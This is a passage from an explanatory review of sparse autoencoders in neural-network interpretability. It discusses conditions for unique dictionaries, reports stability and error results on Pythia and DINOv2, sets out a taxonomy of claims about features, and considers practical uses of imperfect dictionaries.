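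Nelson and colleagues change three parts of the SAE. They let latents have negative amounts, so that one latent can replace an opposite pair. They penalise overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. In one version, they also replace the one-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. The aim is to keep the length of a code close to the length of the representation it produces:

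(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The classical version of this condition applies to every combination of k latents. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that arise from pairs of actual inputs, which makes it practical to measure. They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct the data almost perfectly, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same, up to order and sign. The proof also assumes that for every latent, some two inputs share that latent and no other. This assumption fails when one feature implies another. For example, any two inputs that share the feature "cat" also share "mammal".

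In simulations with independently drawn feature directions, the full method raised the overlap between runs from 0.11 to 0.997, but its results on real networks were mixed.

| Type of SAE | Pythia: error | Pythia: overlap between runs | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| Negative amounts allowed | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
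| … and a penalty on overlapping latents | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| … and a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

The version with the lowest reconstruction error was the least stable on both networks, and the more stable versions reconstructed the data less well than the ordinary SAE. Nelson and colleagues claim lower error and better stability in their summary, but no single version achieved both on real representations. They attribute this to the difficulty of training the five-step encoder. The errors were also 0.15 or more for inputs of length 1, far from the near-perfect reconstruction that the theorem requires.

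If latents can be negative, we should count a latent as shared only when it has the same sign in both inputs. Otherwise, a latent that is positive for "male" and negative for "female" would count as shared by a man and a woman, although they differ on this feature.

### Decoding, identifying and using a feature

Different runs can agree on an incorrect latent. If absorption gives the sparsest account of cats and dogs, every run may produce it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish six claims people make about features, but don't treat them as steps that must follow in order.

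| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Representation | The network's representation contains some information about the feature |
| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can read the feature accurately |
| Identification | We have found the feature's direction, up to order, sign and scale |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same if we replace the representation with its reconstruction |
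| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour by the claimed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of new interventions |

A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how much accessibility depends on the decoder. A network stores two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is right unless both are present. If the features are independent and rare, this decoder explains almost all their variance, while the best linear decoder explains only half. When both features are present, h is 0, the same as when neither is. An SAE given only h can't recover the features in that case, so the input would appear to share nothing with inputs that have one of them.

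In tests by Mueller and colleagues, simple classifiers could read all four concepts from the SAE latents almost perfectly, which supports accessibility. But the splitting of concepts across latents, described earlier, counts against identification. Changing a latent also affected concepts other than the target, which counts against selective control. Even for the most selective type of SAE, the average effect on the target was only 0.84 times the combined effect on the other concepts.

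When Mueller and colleagues changed two latents at once, the effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. These side effects therefore came from each latent's own influence on several concepts, not from interactions between latents. Two latents can act independently of each other even when each affects several concepts.

High readability scores don't show that an SAE's features are uniquely identified either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

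If a violin and a guitar both activate a latent that usually responds to musical instruments, this is evidence that their representations contain the information that both are instruments. To test whether the latent causes the network to treat them alike, we would have to remove its contribution from both representations and check whether their similarity, or the network's output, changes as predicted. Bolik and colleagues measured overlap without making such changes.

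### What imperfect dictionaries are good for

Many uses of SAEs don't require a unique dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tested how well a few latents could detect known concepts in Pythia-160M. All four types of SAE reached about 0.91 accuracy, although their overlap between runs ranged from 0.38 to 0.63. Detecting a concept requires only that some latents carry the information, and these may differ between runs. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that recovered features are useful in particular settings, including monitoring a concept and steering a network.

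If we already know which concept we are looking for, an SAE may not be the best tool. In most of the tests by Mueller and colleagues, classifiers trained on labelled examples tracked the concepts clearly better than SAEs did. An SAE is more useful when nobody has a list of concepts. For example, its latents can suggest that two documents both describe a political conference, and a reader can check this by reading them. The reader doesn't need a unique dictionary for that, and can discard wrong suggestions.
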